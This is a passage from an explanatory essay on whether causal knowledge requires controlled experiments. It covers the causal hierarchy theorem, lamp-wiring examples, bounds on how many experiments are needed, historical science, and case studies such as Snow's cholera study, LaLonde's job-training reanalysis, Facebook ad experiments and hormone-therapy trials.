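|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Half of the treated patients recover (type D), and so do half of the untreated ones (type C). The records therefore show no correlation between drug and recovery, just as they would if the drug were useless and doctors gave it at random. But if everyone got the drug, three-quarters would recover, because type B would too. Knowing that treatment comes before recovery doesn't help distinguish the two cases, since it does so in both.

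Bareinboim and colleagues point out that an observer with data only from the level of seeing cannot reach the level of doing, no matter how much time, memory or data it has. They also caution that the theorem does not rule out learning causes from passive data. It applies to an observer who assumes nothing about the mechanisms, and it shows only that some questions will remain open.

### Three lamps that always agree

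Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, measures how much an observer can miss by only watching. The simplest case can be pictured as three lamps, A, B and C, which are always all on or all off. One switches on and off at random, as if by coin toss, and each of the others has a hidden wire from another lamp, which it instantly copies.

A set of *n* lamps can have *n*<sup>*n*−1</sup> wirings of this kind, so three lamps can have nine. In six of these, the signal runs through the lamps in a chain, such as A→B→C. In the other three, one lamp controls both of the others directly. All nine produce the same record, in which the lamps are all on half the time and all off the other half, so watching for longer gives an observer no more reason to choose one wiring over another.

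Now suppose someone holds lamp A off and watches the other two. A lamp that gets its signal from A, directly or through another lamp, will stay off. Any other lamp will still come on half the time.

| With A held off | Wirings that remain possible |
|---|---|
| B and C both stay off | A→B→C; A→C→B; A controls both |
| Only B stays off | C→A→B |
| Only C stays off | B→A→C |
| B and C both still come on | B→C→A; C→B→A; B controls both; C controls both |

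Holding B off, and then C, distinguishes the remaining possibilities. This works because it makes one lamp's state differ from its source's, which never happens while people only watch. If a bulb burned out by itself, a watcher might learn as much, because the failure would have the same effect as the intervention.

Emadi's main result uses a larger system with one master lamp and two rows of *m* lamps. Every lamp in the upper row copies the master. A lamp in the lower row comes on only if the master and every upper lamp connected to it are on. Each of the *m*² possible connections between the rows can be present or absent, so there are 2<sup>*m*²</sup> possible wirings. As before, they all look the same from outside, because all the lamps go on and off together.

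If someone chose the wiring at random, a passive learner would name it correctly with probability at most

$$2^{-m^2}$$

That is also the chance that a blind guess is right. It is 1 in 512 with three lamps in each row, and less than 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> with ten. The lamps' behavior contains no information about the wiring, so by the data-processing inequality no computer, however powerful, could extract any from it.

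By contrast, *m* interventions are enough. The experimenter holds an upper lamp off, waits until the master next comes on, and sees which lower lamps stay dark, because those are the ones connected to it. With ten lamps per row, each of the ten interventions supplies ten of the hundred missing answers. Emadi also proves that every plan needs at least *m* settings of the lamps in the worst case, since one setting can supply at most *m* answers.

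Emadi built these systems so that watching would fail, and the theorem doesn't show that such cases are common. It does refute the general claim that a good enough reasoner could always work out the causes from what it sees. The bound applies only to a learner that has nothing but the passive record and, as Emadi notes, doesn't cover one that also receives a description of the causes. An AI model that has read about someone else's experiment is in that position, since someone has already intervened.

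*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in trained neural networks. The researchers trained image networks on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits in which the hue of the ink always went with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited individual digits so that hue and shape disagreed, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based answer in 26% of cases, as often as if they had used only hue. Testing the networks on more pictures of the original kind could not have revealed this.

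Khanzadeh and colleagues also wrote a program that keeps a list of possible explanations of a network's behavior, repeatedly picks an edit for which they predict different results, and deletes those whose predictions are wrong. It needed 13.6 edits per picture on average. The procedure guarantees the right answer only if the true explanation is on the initial list. When a network bypassed a part that every listed explanation relied on, the guarantee could be false without warning. Twenty more edits, picked at random, exposed 69% of these false guarantees.

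### How few experiments a perfect planner needs

If experiments are necessary, a better reasoner may still need far fewer of them. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculated the minimum for a planner that makes no mistakes. The task is to find every direct causal link among *N* variables. If the planner can randomize only one variable per experiment, it needs *N* − 1 experiments in the worst case. If it can randomize as many as it likes at once, it needs only

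$$\log_2(N)+1$$

rounded down to a whole number, and when *N* is a power of 2, one of these consists of just watching.

The reason is that one experiment may not settle how two variables, V and W, are related. If the planner randomizes V and leaves W alone, it can see whether V affects W. But if it finds no effect, W may still affect V, because randomizing V cuts it off from its usual causes. If the planner randomizes neither, it can see whether the two are linked but may not learn the direction. If it randomizes both, it learns nothing about the link. So for each pair, the planner must either randomize each variable in turn while leaving the other alone, or randomize one of them in one experiment and neither in another.

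With eight variables, numbered 0 to 7, this plan works:

| Experiment | Variables randomized |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 4 | None |

The pattern comes from writing each variable's number in binary, so that 5 becomes 101. Each of the first three experiments randomizes the variables with a 1 in a particular position. Any two numbers differ in at least one position, so some experiment randomizes one member of the pair and not the other. All three experiments randomize variable 7, or 111, which hides anything that affects it, so the planner just watches in the fourth. With only seven variables, numbered 0 to 6, three experiments would be enough.

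So eight variables take four experiments instead of seven. The saving grows quickly, and 1,024 variables take 11 instead of 1,023. If the equipment limits how many variables the planner can randomize at once, the worst case for 1,024 variables lies in between:

| Most variables randomized at once | Experiments needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 |
| 16 | 191 |
| 256 | 19 |
| No limit | 11 |

These figures hold only under strict conditions:

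- The planner measures every common cause of the variables.
- No variable affects itself through a feedback loop.
- The way the cases were selected does not distort the data.
- The statistical patterns in the data match the causal links exactly, with no coincidences.
- Each experiment has enough cases to show those patterns without error.

The last condition means that one "experiment" could involve thousands of patients. It also explains why Emadi's count looks less favorable. Emadi counts each fixed setting of the lamps separately, while Eberhardt and colleagues count a randomized experiment, which runs through many settings, as one. By their count, the two rows of lamps would take a single experiment, with the entire upper row randomized.

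A planner this good would need 11 experiments to do what an inefficient one does in 1,023. But the minimum number of experiments is never zero, and a planner can get close to that minimum only if it can randomize hundreds of variables at once, which depends on its equipment as well as its intelligence.

### Learning causes from passive data

Researchers do learn about causes without experiments, but only by adding assumptions that rule out the rival models. Four kinds of assumption are common.

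**Measured confounders.** If the invented hospital recorded how ill each patient was, and if nothing else affected both treatment and death, an analyst could get the right answer from the files. The method is to compare patients who are equally ill and then average over the whole population:

$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z)$$

Here z is severity. The formula gives 16% with the drug and 22% without it, the same as a perfect trial would. The weakness is the assumption of "nothing else". Pearl notes that in this simple case the assumptions have no testable consequences in the data, so the records can neither support nor refute them.

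**Faithfulness** is the assumption that when two variables look unrelated, it is because of how the causes are arranged and not because two effects happen to cancel out. It lets an observer infer some of that arrangement from the data. For example, a car may fail to start because the tank is empty or because the battery is dead. Even if these faults are unrelated in cars generally, a full tank makes a dead battery much more likely among cars that won't start. This pattern is typical of two causes with a common effect, so a passive observer can infer which variables are the causes and which is the effect.

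Often the pattern is less helpful. Suppose that when one of the three lamps copies another, it gets it wrong one time in ten. If B is in the middle, it will agree with A and with C 90% of the time each, while A and C will agree with each other only 82% of the time. Someone who watches long enough can now tell that B is in the middle, which reduces the nine possible wirings to three. But A→B→C, C→B→A and "B controls both" produce the same statistics, so the watcher still can't tell which lamp controls the others.

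*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) cites a result that passive data reveal the whole causal model if effects are linear, the noise is not Gaussian (does not follow a bell curve) and there are no hidden common causes. For example, let X be the roll of one die, and let Y be X plus the roll of another. If an observer supposes that X causes Y, the noise is Y − X, which is the second die and varies equally whatever X is. If the observer supposes that Y causes X, the best straight-line prediction of X is half of Y. This prediction is exactly right when Y is 12, because X must be 6, but when Y is 7, X could be anything from 1 to 6. The size of the error therefore depends on Y, which would not happen if the noise were added independently of Y, so the observer can reject this direction. If X and the noise both followed bell curves, both directions would fit equally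 well.

An observer who already has a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others, can often calculate the effect of an intervention from passive data. Pearl describes procedures that take a graph, a question and the available data, and either produce a formula for the answer or show that none exists. Bareinboim (2025) describes an "inference engine" of this sort. Such procedures let thought replace some experiments, because they show in advance which ones would be a waste of time.

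Emadi calculates how much a passive observer could still be missing under different assumptions. The table gives worst cases, counted in yes-or-no answers, with figures for a system of about 20 variables.

| What the observer knows or assumes | Answers still missing | With about 20 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the system is two rows of *m* lamps and a master | *m*² | 100 |
| Faithfulness, and every combination of values sometimes occurs | About log₂(*n*!) for *n* variables | 65 |
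| The graph, but each of *m* pairs of variables has a hidden common cause | *m* | 10 |
| The graph, with no hidden common causes, and every combination of values sometimes occurs | None | 0 |
| Linear effects, independent non-Gaussian noise, and a system with a finite description | None | 0 |

So the right assumptions can replace an experiment. It also matters that every combination of values sometimes occurs. The perfect lamps always match, so even someone with a complete wiring diagram could not be sure from the records how a lamp would respond if two of its sources differed.

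This is a good reply to anyone who holds that causes can never be learned by watching. But an observer generally cannot confirm by watching that its assumptions are true. Any passive data fit at least two models equally well that disagree about the effects of an intervention. An assumption strong enough to settle the effects must rule out one of these models, and the data cannot justify doing so. Ibeling and Icard compare their results to the no-free-lunch theorems for learning programs, which also show that an observer must bring assumptions to the data.

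Passive data can still prove some assumptions wrong. A causal graph may imply that two variables are unrelated when the records show a relationship. In the dice example, the data refute the claim that Y causes X with simple added noise, but not the claim that Y causes X by a more complicated rule, because a complicated enough rule can produce any pattern between two variables in either direction.

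Defenders of faithfulness argue that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence, and Ibeling and Icard cite a proof that it has probability zero if the strengths of the effects are set at random. But some systems work by cancelling effects. In a house with a good thermostat, the furnace burns more fuel on colder days, which keeps the indoor temperature the same. Fuel use and indoor temperature look unrelated, even though the furnace heats the house. Living things regulate themselves in similar ways, so such cancellation may be common in biology.

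Knowledge from outside the data, such as how a machine was built, may also give an observer good grounds for an assumption. Much of that knowledge comes from someone's earlier interventions, though some does not. Experiments can also test conclusions that observation alone can't settle. If an analyst predicts from hospital files that a drug will cut deaths from 22% to 16%, a randomized trial can check that prediction without assuming that severity is the only confounder.

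### What no intervention can settle

Even experiments can't answer some questions at the level of imagining. In two imaginary towns, half of all patients recover, whether or not they take a certain drug. In the first town, the drug does nothing. In the second, it cures the half who would have died without it and kills the half who would have recovered. A randomized trial of any size would find 50% recovery in each group in both towns. Yet if a patient takes the drug and dies, the drug caused the death only in the second town.

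Emadi uses pairs of mechanisms like these to build systems that no number of interventions on their variables can tell apart. The underlying obstacle, as *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) explains, is that nobody can both give a person a treatment and withhold it from them. Treating the person later doesn't solve this, because by then the person has changed or died.

The steroid trial has the same gap. Among patients on oxygen, 23.3% died with dexamethasone and 26.2% without it. The drug may have saved 2.9% of patients and killed no one. But the same figures would result if it saved all 26.2% who would have died without it and killed 23.3% who would have lived. There are sound medical reasons to reject the second explanation, but the death rates alone do not rule it out.

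Researchers usually close this gap by assuming that a treatment harms nobody. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026), which is about choosing the most useful set of experiments for a given budget, counts such an assumption against the same budget as real trials. The amount counted represents how much the researcher commits to by making the assumption, because no trial could measure the quantity directly.

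Some questions about what might have been can be answered. One example in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) is how people who would have taken one treatment fare under another. Doctors can find out by asking each patient which treatment they would choose, recording the answer, and then assigning the treatment at random.

Someone who knew the full mechanism could answer all such questions. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this by inventing a disease, a drug and a complete set of rules for who gets the drug and who survives. Patients who take the drug survive more often than those who don't, 74% against 32%, but giving it to everyone would lower survival from 40% to 25%. From the rules, they calculate that only about 2% of the patients who died without the drug would have lived with it. No experiment could have produced that number, because those patients are already dead. But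 the calculation is correct only if the rules are. Ibeling and Icard prove that no assumption strong enough to answer every question of this kind from observations and experiments can itself be verified statistically, even by an observer who can run every possible experiment any number of times.

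## How well observation and reasoning do without experiments

The causal hierarchy theorem shows that passive data leave some causal questions open. It doesn't show how often people who rely on such data reach false conclusions, and many claims are not about causes. People were already arguing in the seventeenth century about whether knowledge requires experiments. According to Science News' *Lab tests aren't the answer for every science question*, the chemist Robert Boyle, who used an air pump to study gases, held that proper knowledge of nature had to rest on facts produced by experiment. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes, whose model of knowledge was geometry, disagreed.

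### Mathematical proof

Hobbes was right that geometry doesn't need experiments, and neither does the proof that there is no largest prime number. If you multiply all the primes on any finite list and add 1, none of them divides the result exactly, so the result must have a prime factor that is not on the list.

Checking examples, the closest thing in mathematics to passive observation, is much less reliable. In 1919 George Pólya guessed that however far past 1 someone counts, at least half the numbers so far will have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). The first exception is 906,150,257, so someone who checked the first 900 million cases would have found only support for a false idea. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that an exception had to exist, two decades before anyone identified the first one. In 2026, AI systems also settled several famous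 problems by proof or counterexample.

People also make mistakes in proofs. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any flat map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a gap in it just by thinking about the argument.

A machine proof checker does some of this work automatically, accepting a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, but after years of work the referees were only 99% certain of it. Hales then led a project to rewrite the whole proof so that a computer could check it, which finished in 2014.

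A checker of this kind is a control in the broader sense because it rules out one specific source of error, invalid steps. Running it is not a controlled experiment on the theorem, since nobody changes anything about prime numbers or spheres. But its users can run a small experiment on the checker itself by giving it a negative control, a deliberately broken proof that it should reject.

The checker cannot verify that the theorem expresses what its author meant. In Lean, a widely used proof language, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because those can't be negative. An author who forgets this may prove something true but different from what they intended. Someone has to compare the formal statement with the original idea to catch the mistake.

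A proof also doesn't show whether its axioms describe the world. Euclid's axioms imply that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, and for two thousand years nearly everyone took this to be a fact about space. It is slightly wrong near massive bodies. Astronomers got some of the first evidence of this by photographing stars near the sun during the eclipse of 1919, so they corrected the error by passive observation.

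### Evidence of past events

Geologists and paleontologists mostly study events they cannot repeat. In *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method* (2001), the philosopher Carol Cleland argues that good historical scientists start with several rival explanations and look for a "smoking gun", a trace that one of them explains much better than the others. She quotes and rejects the claim by Henry Gee, an editor at the journal *Nature*, that hypotheses about the remote past "can never be tested by experiment, and so they are unscientific".

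Her main example is the extinction of the dinosaurs at the end of the Cretaceous period, about 66 million years ago. Before 1980, the proposed causes included disease, climate change, volcanoes and a meteorite. That year Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues reported that a thin layer of clay from the time of the extinction contained far more iridium than the rock above and below it. Iridium is rare at the earth's surface but common in meteorites. It is also common deep inside the earth, so volcanoes remained a possible source.

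Geologists then found that the same layer contained quartz grains damaged by a violent shock, and they knew of no way for volcanoes to produce so many. This was strong evidence of an impact, though not yet of what killed the dinosaurs. Cleland says that to link the impact to the extinction, paleontologists also had to establish that the dinosaurs had died out fairly quickly at around the same time. In 1991 researchers identified a buried crater of the right age, about 180 km wide, on the coast of Mexico.

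Bayes' rule explains why this worked without an intervention. For two rival hypotheses, impact (I) and volcanoes (V), and the evidence of the quartz (Q), it can be written as

$$\frac{P(I\mid Q)}{P(V\mid Q)}=\frac{P(Q\mid I)}{P(Q\mid V)}\times\frac{P(I)}{P(V)}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a geologist initially thinks volcanoes are ten times as likely as an impact, and that so much shocked quartz is a thousand times as likely after an impact as after eruptions. After finding the quartz, the geologist should think an impact is a hundred times as likely as volcanoes. The angina surgeons couldn't do this with their records because both their hypotheses predicted the same thing.

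The factor of a thousand has to be based on evidence. Geologists knew what shocked quartz looked like partly from nuclear test sites and from laboratory experiments that subjected quartz to enormous pressures. So experiments helped, though geologists could have learned much of this by comparing known meteorite craters with known volcanoes.

Cleland agrees that historical scientists use laboratories, but mostly to interpret traces or test background assumptions. In the 1950s, Stanley Miller passed electrical discharges through methane, hydrogen, ammonia and water, and produced amino acids. His experiment showed that some building blocks of life can form in that mixture, but not that life began that way. Scientists later doubted that Earth's early atmosphere contained much methane or ammonia.

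Cleland also warns against treating computer models as experiments. Early climate simulations implied that if the earth ever froze over completely, it would stay frozen. The modelers had left out volcanoes, an error that more computing power would not have fixed. Volcanoes would keep releasing carbon dioxide until the planet warmed enough to melt the ice.

Cleland's case for historical science rests on an idea from the philosopher David Lewis, the *asymmetry of overdetermination*. An event usually leaves far more traces than anyone needs to infer that it happened. A burglar who wants to leave no evidence must separately remove every footprint, fingerprint and flake of skin, but could have prevented them all by not committing the burglary. Predicting an event is harder than detecting a past one, because the event may depend on many conditions that nobody has noticed. Cleland concludes that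 experimenters need controls to deal with those unknown conditions, while historical scientists can use the surplus of traces, so neither method is inferior.

*Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) replies that the conclusion doesn't follow, because the past can be overdetermined by its traces even when the evidence people have underdetermines it. A coin toss in ancient Rome sent out light that is still traveling through space, but nobody can catch up with it to see how the coin landed. Cleland accepts that traces fade and may disappear, so her argument gives researchers a reason to keep looking for a smoking gun but doesn't guarantee that there is one to find. Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, adds that her account fits much of geology well but that some important research on the past doesn't look for a smoking gun.

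Astronomers are in a similar position. In the 1960s Robert Dicke's group at Princeton predicted that if the universe had begun in a hot "big bang", faint microwaves with a temperature a few degrees above absolute zero should now be arriving from every direction. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson had already picked up such a signal with a sensitive antenna built for satellite communication, but they couldn't explain it. The rival steady-state theory, in which the universe had no beginning, had no natural explanation for it.

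Penzias and Wilson could only observe the sky, but they could experiment on their antenna. They compared its signal with that of a reference source cooled by liquid helium and cleared out the pigeons nesting inside, but the signal persisted. So they drew their conclusion about the sky from passive observation, using an instrument they trusted partly because of these controls.

Astronomers can also discover mistakes through observation. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he said it would be. Le Verrier later proposed another unknown planet, which he called Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades without finding it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. Le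 Verrier had reasoned equally well both times, and telescope observations showed which prediction was right.

### Cholera and London's water

The physician John Snow believed that people caught cholera by swallowing something from the waste of cholera patients, often in their drinking water. Most doctors blamed bad air. In *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855), Snow tested his idea by comparing the customers of two London water companies, the Southwark and Vauxhall Company and the Lambeth Company.

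Both companies had been taking water from a part of the Thames that received the city's sewage. In 1852 Lambeth moved its intake upstream, beyond London's sewage, while its competitor stayed where it was. The two companies had once competed for the same customers, so in many streets their pipes ran side by side, and neighbors drank different water. These are Snow's figures for the first seven weeks of the 1854 epidemic:

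| Water supply | Houses | Cholera deaths | Deaths per 10,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall | 40,046 | 1,263 | 315 |
| Lambeth | 26,107 | 98 | 37 |
| Rest of London | 256,423 | 1,422 | 59 |

Many residents didn't know which company supplied their water, so Snow identified the supplier by testing the water for salt. Southwark and Vauxhall's water had about forty times as much salt as Lambeth's.

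One weakness of the comparison is that the totals include districts that only one company served, where people may have differed in other ways. Snow didn't yet know how many houses each company supplied in the districts that both served, where the comparison would have been fairest.

The 1849 epidemic provides a check, because both companies supplied dirty water then. That year, 2,261 people died of cholera in the districts that only the Southwark and Vauxhall company served, and 3,905 died in the districts the companies shared. In 1854, deaths rose by 9% to 2,458 in the first group and fell by 35% to 2,547 in the shared districts. Any lasting difference between the two groups of districts, such as poverty, would have been there in both years, so it can't easily explain why deaths fell only in the shared districts.

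The size of the effect also matters. Suppose that the water made no difference, and that some hidden factor, such as overcrowding, caused the gap. If the factor was present in a share *p*<sub>1</sub> of the Southwark and Vauxhall houses and a share *p*<sub>0</sub> of the Lambeth houses, and raised the death rate from *r*<sub>0</sub> to *r*<sub>1</sub>, then

$$\frac{\text{rate in first group}}{\text{rate in second group}}=\frac{p_1r_1+(1-p_1)r_0}{p_0r_1+(1-p_0)r_0}\le\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

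The two sides are equal only if nobody dies without the factor (*r*<sub>0</sub> = 0), because deaths from other causes bring the two rates closer together. The observed ratio is more than eight, so the hidden factor would have to be more than eight times as common in one company's houses as in the other's. That is implausible for neighbors on the same streets. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used the same inequality to defend the conclusion that smoking causes lung cancer, which researchers had also reached without randomizing anyone.

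Whether Snow's study counts as a controlled experiment depends on whether the investigator has to make the intervention. Lambeth intervened by changing its customers' water, and Southwark and Vauxhall's customers served as the comparison. Snow called it an experiment "on the grandest scale". But nobody had assigned houses to companies at random, which would have ensured that the choice of company was unrelated to other cholera risks. Snow had to argue for that from local knowledge.

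The claim that observers need controlled experiments is much easier to defend if natural experiments count, but then it no longer implies that an observer must act. A machine that only read old records could learn from Lambeth's decision as Snow did, though it would still have to find a case where something unrelated to the outcome had determined who received which treatment.

### Job training

In most observational studies, researchers have no such luck and must adjust for differences between the groups. The best way to test these adjustments is to apply them to a question that researchers have already answered with a randomized trial.

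In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde tested whether statistical methods could reproduce the result of a randomized trial without its control group. The trial had randomly assigned places in a training program for Americans with very poor job prospects. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, retell the study and reanalyze its data. For the 722 men in LaLonde's sample, the trial showed that the program had raised 1978 earnings by about $886. LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from national surveys, as an analyst without a trial would have to do. In one survey, the men had earned an average of $19,000 in 1975, compared with $3,000 for the trainees. LaLonde applied the standard statistical adjustments of the time, and many of the resulting estimates implied that the training had greatly reduced earnings.

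In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a more hopeful conclusion. They used a smaller group of trainees whose 1974 earnings were also on record, and compared them only with similar survey members. Their estimates came close to the trial's figure of $1,794 for this group.

Imbens and Xu tried ten methods on the smaller group, including several based on machine learning. Many of the estimates came close to the benchmark when the comparison group came from one survey, but with the other survey they ranged from $4 to $2,420. Imbens and Xu then dropped people who had no good counterpart in the other group. The methods agreed better with each other after that, but all gave negative estimates, while the trial's figure for the remaining trainees was $306. The samples were small enough that this gap could be due to chance. The methods also failed on LaLonde's original group.

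The agreement between methods is weak evidence, because an unrecorded difference between trainees and others, such as perseverance, would make all the methods wrong in the same way.

Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test, in which they estimated the training's effect on earnings in 1975, before the training took place, so the true effect had to be zero. The randomized comparison gave an estimate near zero, but every method that relied on the surveys gave a large negative one. LaLonde had run a similar test and got similar results.

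A placebo test is a negative control that uses only passive data, so an analyst with no trial could have run it and learned not to trust the survey comparisons. The test could not have shown that the right answer was $886. Passing it does not prove that an estimate is right either, although Imbens and Xu give an example where a pass is reassuring. In a study of how lottery prizes affect people's work, the size of the prize had no apparent effect on earnings in the years before the win.

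### Advertising

LaLonde's surveys recorded only a few facts about each person, so richer data might have solved the problem. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested this on 663 randomized experiments by Facebook advertisers, with about 7.9 billion records and more than 5,000 facts about each user. They ignored the randomized control groups and compared users who had seen an ad with eligible users who had not. They adjusted for differences between the groups using two deep-learning methods.

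*Lift* is the percentage by which an ad increases an action such as buying. These are the median figures:

| Action | Lift in the randomized experiments | Best observational method | Other observational method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing a page or similar | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Adding to a shopping cart or similar | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Buying or similar | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Suppose people who saw an ad made 105 purchases and would have made 100 without it, a lift of 5%. If the method estimates that they would have made only 85, it will attribute 20 purchases to the ad instead of 5, a lift of about 24%. Facebook's system shows ads to people it predicts will respond, so those who see an ad tend to be more likely to buy even without it. The method has to correct for this almost perfectly, because slightly misestimating how many purchases they would have made without the ad causes a large error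 in the lift.

Gordon and colleagues think the problem lies more in the data than in the methods. Facebook picks each ad in an automatic auction and doesn't keep a full record of what went into each decision. If they are right, a superintelligence with the same 5,000 facts might do little better. But better records might make an experiment unnecessary. Gordon and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Tunuguntla, who had detailed data on individual bids and recovered the result of a randomized experiment without using its control group.

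### Hormones and heart disease

The best-known disagreement in medicine between observational studies and experiments concerns hormone therapy after menopause. *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention*, by Grodstein, Manson and colleagues, followed 70,533 American nurses for up to twenty years. After adjustment for age, weight, smoking and other risks, women on hormones had 39% fewer major coronary events, such as heart attacks, than women who had never taken them.

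*Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 analysis that combined many observational studies by other researchers and found a similar reduction, of 30% to 34% depending on the type of hormone. Then the Women's Health Initiative randomly assigned 16,608 women to take either estrogen plus progestin or a placebo. *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) reports that the investigators stopped the trial early, after about five years, because the harms outweighed the benefits. Coronary heart disease was 29% more common among women taking the hormones, or about 7 extra cases a year per 10,000 women.

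People often tell this story as a simple defeat for observational research. But the two studies agreed about several other outcomes. In this table, a figure above 1 means a higher risk for women on estrogen plus progestin:

| Outcome | Nurses' study | Randomized trial |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 0.64 | 1.29 |
| Stroke | 1.45 | 1.41 |
| Breast cancer | 1.66 | 1.26 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 2.1 (any hormone therapy) | 2.13 |

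The disagreement may arise partly because women who chose hormones were healthier to begin with, which is the usual explanation. But healthier women should also have had fewer strokes, and the nurses on hormones had more.

Bhupathiraju, Grodstein and colleagues (2016), in *Exogenous Hormone Use*, emphasize timing instead. Most of the nurses who took hormones began near menopause, whereas most women in the trial were many years past it. Among the nurses, heart disease was less common only in those who had started early. When researchers analyzed the nurses' data as if they came from a trial, differences in timing and length of follow-up explained most of the discrepancy between the two studies. Several of these authors had worked on the nurses' study and had a reason to defend it. The nurses' study may also have missed early harm, because it asked about hormone use only every two years and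 could overlook women who had a heart attack soon after starting.

Experts have not settled the matter. In February 2026, the American drug regulator approved new labels for six hormone products, removing statements about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from their most prominent warning (FDA, 2026). Castanet's *FDA will remove long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* reports that officials cited studies that found few risks for women who start treatment before 60 or within ten years of menopause, while other experts, including some whose research had led to the warning, disputed the wider claims of benefit. The trial corrected a belief about older women, but its average result was a poor guide to the effects on younger women.

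Bolland, Grey and colleagues (2015), in *Concordance of Results from Randomized and Observational Analyses within the Same Study*, compared the two kinds of study without these differences between groups of women. They used another Women's Health Initiative trial, which had randomly assigned 36,282 women to take either calcium and vitamin D or a placebo, but let them take their own supplements as well. They first compared women assigned calcium and vitamin D with women assigned the placebo, including only those who took no supplements of their own. Then, within the placebo group, they compared women who had chosen to take supplements with women who hadn't.

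The two comparisons broadly agreed on five of eight outcomes. For heart attacks, the randomized comparison gave a relative risk of 1.20, while the observational one gave 0.97. Matching the women on a score that combined 52 characteristics moved the observational figure further from the randomized one, to 0.90. Chance may account for some of the disagreement, because the randomized figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.97 to 1.48.

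### Imitating a trial with records

Researchers have since become better at designing observational studies. In *target trial emulation*, they write down the randomized trial they would like to run, including who could join and when follow-up would begin, and then choose patient records to match. *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* credits the method with exposing design flaws that caused many of the old disagreements.

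A careful thinker can spot one such flaw, immortal time bias, without an experiment. Suppose researchers compare people who took a drug for five years with people who never took it, and count deaths from the start. Nobody in the first group can have died in the first five years, so the drug will look protective even if it does nothing.

The RCT-DUPLICATE project used three American databases of insurance claims to imitate 32 drug trials. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials* reports that the team picked trials that mattered to regulators and whose treatments and outcomes could be measured from the claims. The correlation between the results of the imitations and those of the trials was 0.82, where 1 would be perfect. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the team imitated most closely, although the researchers grouped the trials this way only after seeing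 the results.

A later review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It collected 106 such pairs from 49 studies and found a correlation of 0.58 between their results, rising to 0.83 for the 62 closest imitations. On average, the imitations neither overstated nor understated the effects, because errors in the two directions cancelled out, but the estimate was more than 20% off in about four out of ten pairs.

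The trials had already been published, so all these researchers could have known the results in advance. Some may have adjusted their methods until their results matched, or left results that didn't match unpublished. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier review by Hemkens and colleagues, which covered 16 comparisons where the study of routine health records came before the trials. The health-record studies markedly overestimated the benefits of treatment.

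Drug studies in general vary even more. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* examines 29 reviews and finds little average difference between observational studies and trials. But 43.2% of the differences were extreme by the paper's definition, and in 17.6% of cases the difference was statistically significant and the results pointed in opposite directions. The small average difference can reassure a regulator who wants to know whether observational studies are biased overall, but not a patient deciding whether to take one particular drug.

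### How often experts' ideas work

Websites can cheaply run randomized experiments, called A/B tests, by showing two versions of a page to different visitors. Companies rarely build a feature they expect to fail, so the results of these tests roughly measure how well experts predict what will help.

Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016), who worked on experiments at Microsoft, reported that about a third of the ideas tested there produced a significant improvement, another third made no significant difference, and the rest made things worse. Other reported success rates are lower. GrowthBook, which sells testing software, lists 15% for Microsoft's search engine Bing and 10% for Netflix and Booking.com. AB Tasty, another software company, reports that 20 of 250 ideas for improving search at Airbnb helped, or 8%.

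These figures may understate how often experts are right, because teams test ideas they are unsure of. Most of the easy gains are also gone on a website that has already had years of improvements, and some ideas help too little for the test to detect. Still, if Microsoft had relied on the designers' judgment alone, it would have launched the one-third of its ideas that did harm.

The tests are sometimes wrong too. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 ideas work, that a test detects 80% of those, and that 2.5% of the useless ones look like improvements by chance. The tests will pick out 80 good ideas and about 22 useless ones, so about 22% of the apparent successes will be false. A single positive result is weaker evidence when good ideas are rarer, so a careful company repeats the test.

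### Which claims need experiments

| Kind of claim | What can settle it without an experiment | Role of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem | A proof | Beside the point, except for testing a proof checker |
| A past event, such as an impact | Traces that the rival explanations make improbable | Helpful for learning what the traces mean |
| A large effect, such as dirty water on cholera | A natural experiment, or a gap too big for any believable confounder | Helpful, but often dispensable |
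| A small effect of something people choose or others choose for them, such as an ad | Very good records of how the choice came about, which rarely exist | Usually necessary in practice |

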